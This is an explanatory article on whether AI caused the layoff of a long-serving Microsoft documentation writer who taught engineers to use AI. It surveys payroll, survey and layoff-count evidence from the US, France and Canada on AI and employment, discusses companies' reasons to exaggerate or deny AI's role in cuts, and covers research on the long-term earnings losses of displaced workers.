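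One decision may also have led to both the lesson and the layoff. If Microsoft had decided that engineers should write more of their own documentation, it would need someone to train them and would later need fewer documentation staff. In that case, AI would be part of the reason for the layoff, but Williams's teaching would not, because someone else would have taught the engineers if she had refused.

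*Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (Betz, 2026) reports Microsoft's denial that AI is replacing the jobs it cut. Even if that denial covered Williams, it would not settle whether teaching colleagues to use AI cost Williams the job, because the replacement could be an engineer using AI.

Microsoft could use its internal records to test whether teaching engineers to use AI led to layoffs. If it did, documentation staff in product groups whose engineers were trained should have lost their jobs more often than similar staff in other groups, and those engineers should have begun publishing more pages themselves. If the cuts were just as deep in groups without training, a general budget cut or reorganization would be a more likely cause. Microsoft would need to compare groups with similar products and costs, because it might have offered the training first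 where it already planned to reduce staff.

Whether experts hide what they know may depend more on why they think a colleague was laid off than on the real reason. An expert who reads that Microsoft laid off a colleague in the middle of an AI lesson may decline the next request to teach, even if the layoff had nothing to do with the lesson. The company could reduce that risk by explaining how it chose which positions to cut, or by giving the people who still teach a written guarantee.

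## What employment data show about AI and layoffs

Only Microsoft has the records that would show whether it laid off particular employees because of AI. But economists have used payroll records and government surveys covering millions of workers to look for effects of AI on whole occupations. The clearest result so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. There is much less evidence that they are laying off more people with long experience.

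### How researchers measure AI exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Most estimates start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical tasks of each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) used ratings of each task by people and by GPT-4. In the version most studies use, a task scores 1 if a large language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average score of its tasks. For example, if writers have ten tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, their exposure is 0.6.

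Other measures draw on records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by task, and by whether the user handed the task over or worked on it with the model. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analyzed conversations with the company's Copilot and listed technical writers among the 40 occupations to which AI was most applicable.

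A high exposure score alone doesn't show whether companies will cut jobs or produce more. To see which has happened, researchers compare employment in more and less exposed jobs over time. Suppose employment falls 5% in the more exposed jobs and grows 3% in the less exposed ones. A recession that affected all jobs equally would lower both figures by about the same amount, so the 8-point gap is a better clue to AI's effect than the 5% fall.

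The comparison misleads if something other than AI affects exposed jobs more than others. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If software companies hired less because borrowing had become expensive, many exposed jobs would have disappeared even without AI. Earlier over-hiring can have the same effect. If a company grew from 100 writers to 130 during the pandemic and then cut 30, it would be back to 100, but a study with data only from late 2022 onward might record a 23% fall.

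### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses anonymized records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the GPT-4 ratings, and measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022.

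The economists found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 young people in them in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, or 19% fewer. The widely quoted 19% is this shortfall relative to less exposed jobs, not the fall in employment. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, according to the economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

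The gap nearly disappears among older workers. The table below compares employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. A negative number means employment growth was lower in the most exposed occupations.

| Age | Gap in percentage points | 95% margin of error | Gap after adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|---|
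| 22–25 | −17.9 | ±7.1 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | ±6.5 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | ±5.9 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | ±6.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | ±6.3 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | ±5.7 | −2.9 |

Critics challenged the paper as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. The revised paper tests several other explanations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap for the youngest group only from 17.9 points to 17.8. But that sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, which suggests that over-hiring in the technology industry isn't the main cause.

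The longer data series also helps show whether the decline was just a correction of pandemic over-hiring. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points during the pandemic and was back near its old level by November 2022. A simple correction would have stopped there, but employment fell roughly another 17 points. The decline also continued long after interest rates had peaked, so the cause is probably something more lasting, though not necessarily AI.

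Education is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs employ more college graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap for the youngest group, from 18 points to 9. School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case AI explains less of the gap. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

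The economists' best evidence that AI is responsible is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where users mostly work with it. Interest rates or school closures would not obviously produce that pattern. Even so, they describe their results as early indicators, not as proof of what caused the decline.

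The 19% may also be too large for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap could be due to chance. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar in the two sources, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. These industries are the closest to Microsoft's, so the evidence is stronger for software companies than for hospitals or schools.

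### Results from France and Canada

A French study found a similar decline in hiring. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on October 8, 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Permanent contracts are the most secure form of employment in France. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the age range as 21 to 29 and the decline as 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

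Fewer contracts also ended. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The two French results are compatible because an employer can slow its hiring without shrinking if its existing staff also leave less often.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office jobs and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. This makes the effect of AI hard to separate from that of remote work, which may discourage companies from hiring beginners because they are harder to train at a distance. Adjusting the American payroll data for remote work reduces the gap for the youngest group only slightly, to 15.2 points. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work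 explained much more of the pattern.

Canadian researchers reached a less worrying conclusion. Statistics Canada studied labor force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, meaning all departures from jobs, whether voluntary or not. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the main hiring rates, comparing the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026:

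| Group in Canada | Hiring rate in 2022 | Hiring rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, low AI exposure | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Ages 15–29, jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Young Canadians' hiring rate fell more in the jobs that AI affects least, the opposite of what would be expected if AI were the main cause. Coding jobs did worse, but their hiring rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said companies may have been adjusting after hiring too many people.

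The three studies disagree less than the headlines suggest, partly because they measure different things. The American economists counted people in jobs, the French ones counted new permanent contracts, and the Canadian ones calculated hiring and separation rates and checked whether they were historically unusual. An unremarkable decline in hiring can produce a large employment gap if it lasts several years.

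The Canadian age group is also much wider, including teenagers in shops and restaurants as well as graduates in their first office job. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a third of the group, and hiring fell 15% for them but stayed the same for the rest, the group's average would fall by only 5%.

Canada's less exposed jobs are also a poor comparison group for this period. Mehdi mentions US tariffs, rapid population growth and immigration shocks as other influences on the labor market. If these reduced hiring in shops and restaurants, employment there could have fallen alongside office employment, hiding an effect of AI on office jobs. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes Canada's weak youth job market partly to the slowing economy.

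AI may have had a bigger effect in the United States. According to the ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market*, effects can be expected there first because some of the most advanced companies adopted AI early and American employers can adjust their workforces more easily. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that more than 90% of firms in Canada use AI in some form but only 2% report a return so far. A company that has gained nothing from AI has little reason to hire fewer people because of it, unless it expects large gains soon.

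### Experienced employees and technical writers

Williams had worked at Microsoft for 24 years, so she is almost certainly over 40 and outside the group with the clearest decline in employment. In the American payroll data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that older workers' employment stayed fairly stable or grew even in exposed occupations where young people's employment fell, such as customer service.

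This doesn't rule out some harm to older employees. For people of 50 and over, the margin of error allows for a gap of up to about 6.6 points. One result, based on data released in March 2025, also suggests a small negative effect. Employment of people over 50 grew about 3.7 points more slowly for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of Claude. The estimate from later data is in the same direction but far too imprecise to confirm the effect.

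A steady separation rate also doesn't show that layoffs are steady, because it includes resignations. Suppose 12 out of 100 employees resign in a normal year and their employer lays off 3. In a weak job market, only 7 might resign while the employer lays off 5. Total separations would fall from 15 to 12, although layoffs had risen by two-thirds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and separations had fallen since 2022 across all age groups, so layoffs could be rising while resignations fall.

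Unemployment claims are a better way to find layoffs, since people who resign usually can't claim benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. That finding is closer to Williams's situation than the data on 22-year-olds, but it covers only one state and is not conclusive.

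Elsewhere, researchers have mostly found a slowdown in hiring. An Irish government report concluded that AI had affected the labor market mainly through recruitment, "rather than through the displacement of existing workers", according to Gizmodo. The Bank of Canada found that people in occupations highly exposed to AI had become more likely to be unemployed since 2019, mainly because those without a job took longer to find one. Workers in these occupations lost or left jobs about as often as workers in less exposed ones.

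Technical writers are too small a group for most of these methods. The United States has roughly 50,000 of them, and the monthly Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 of the country's more than 130 million households. A typical month's sample would therefore include about two dozen technical writers, with only a few of them over 50. An apparent loss of a quarter of technical writing jobs might just mean that the sample happened to include six fewer technical writers.

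Payroll data would work better because a sample of four million employees could include a thousand or more technical writers. That would be enough to follow the occupation as a whole, but not to study experienced writers at software companies separately. The broad exposure groups can't fill this gap because they combine technical writers with many other occupations, so writing jobs could be shrinking quickly while the group's average rises. West's account of layoffs on a Microsoft documentation team is better evidence about that team than the national figures are, but it can't show what is happening to the occupation.

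### Counting layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A more direct approach is to count the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a company that helps laid-off employees find work, publishes the best-known American count every month. Its staff collect announced job cuts from company statements, press reports and WARN notices, and record the reason the employer gives for each cut. In 2025 the firm counted about 1.2 million announced cuts, and employers named AI as the reason for about 55,000 of them, or 4.6%. The Globe and Mail similarly reported that AI adoption caused fewer than 5% of US layoffs in one year.

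The figure depends on what employers say. If a company announces 1,000 cuts and blames AI, the count rises by 1,000, even if AI can do only a tenth of the work. The count leaves out cuts blamed on "restructuring", even if the restructuring was possible only because of AI. Since Microsoft denied that AI was replacing the roles it cut in July, those 4,800 layoffs would not normally count as AI layoffs. The count also covers announced plans, which companies sometimes change, and it can miss small layoffs that nobody announces.

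In March 2025, New York State added a question to its WARN form asking employers whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoff. Employers who answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. No employer answered yes in the first months. The question applies only to layoffs large enough to require a notice in New York, and the state relies on the employer's own judgment. It is unclear how an employer should answer if AI made half a team unnecessary but the timing of the layoffs depended on a weak quarter.

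In 2025, employers blamed AI for tens of thousands of layoffs in announcements but did not, at first, blame it on New York's form. This is partly because most of the announced cuts were in other states. Press releases and government forms also have different readers. Mentioning AI in a press release may impress investors, but doing so on a government form brings no reward and might prompt questions from officials or lawyers.

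### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to deny

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that have other causes. It can make a company that hired too many people or lost customers look efficient and modern. A company that sells AI gains even more, because its own layoffs advertise its product.

The French Treasury reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first layoffs attributable to AI were mainly in finance and information technology, the most exposed industries, but that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. The Globe and Mail gives Amazon as an example of layoffs with another explanation, because the company acknowledged that it was reversing excessive pandemic hiring. But in June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce. Some jobs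 could have been cut because of AI and others because of the earlier overhiring, but an outsider can't tell how many of each.

A company can also have good reasons to deny AI's role. If it blames AI for layoffs, politicians may propose taxes or restrictions, and customers may object. Microsoft has to keep its own staff willing to use and teach AI, and other companies' employees willing to accept Copilot. A denial can be accurate and still leave out a lot, as Microsoft's July memo did.

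Surveys reduce both temptations, because a single company's answers don't usually become public. In Canada, almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49. A euro-area survey analyzed by the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. This may only mean that successful companies can afford more AI. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

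These answers suggest that AI caused few layoffs up to early 2026, so exaggerating AI's role looks like a bigger problem in public announcements than denying it. For an individual layoff at Microsoft, however, denial is the greater concern, because the company has more to lose than most by admitting that AI replaced an employee who taught others to use it.

What happens to the work after a layoff would be better evidence. If a company blames AI for cutting 50 writers and soon hires 40 contractors to do the same work, the explanation was probably AI washing. If a company denies that AI was behind the cuts, but output holds steady with half the writers and no new contractors, the denial deserves less trust.

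### Earnings after the loss of a long-held job

People who lose a job after many years often earn less for a long time, whatever the reason for the layoff. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using Pennsylvania administrative records from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left during a large reduction in staff. They estimated the losses by comparing these people's earnings with those of similar long-serving employees who kept their jobs.

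Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs, as struggling employers cut hours and pay. Their earnings dropped sharply when the job ended and then only partly recovered. Five or six years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. The losses were large even for people who found new jobs at similar firms, and they varied only slightly with age and sex.

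A long-serving employee has usually learned things that are more useful to the current employer than to any other. Williams, for example, presumably knew which engineers to ask about Intune and how Microsoft approves a page. Seniority may also have raised the employee's pay above what a new employer would offer. And people who stay somewhere for decades often do so because the job suits them unusually well, so the next one is likely to suit them less.

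Later research supports that last explanation. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied people in Washington State, where Microsoft is based, who lost long-held jobs around the 2008 financial crisis. Their lasting earnings losses came mostly from lower hourly wages rather than shorter hours. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a good match between a particular worker and employer.

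Being laid off costs workers much more when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter estimated that mass layoffs cost men with at least three years' service a total of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over 20 years if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $150,000 (an invented figure), the lower estimate is $210,000. Eight weeks' severance, the minimum in Microsoft's October exit offer, would be about $23,000, though the company pays more for longer service.

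These averages can't predict what will happen to Williams. Many of the Pennsylvania workers had lost jobs in declining heavy industries, while she worked for a profitable software company and has experience teaching people to use AI. The payroll data are also somewhat encouraging for her, because starting pay has risen slightly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs than for those hired into less exposed ones.

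Getting hired may be harder than keeping a job. Employers' reluctance to recruit has mostly hurt young people so far, because they are looking for their first jobs. Experienced employees are protected only while they keep their positions. Once laid off, they compete for the same reduced number of openings, and the Bank of Canada's results suggest that finding work takes longer in occupations that AI can partly do.
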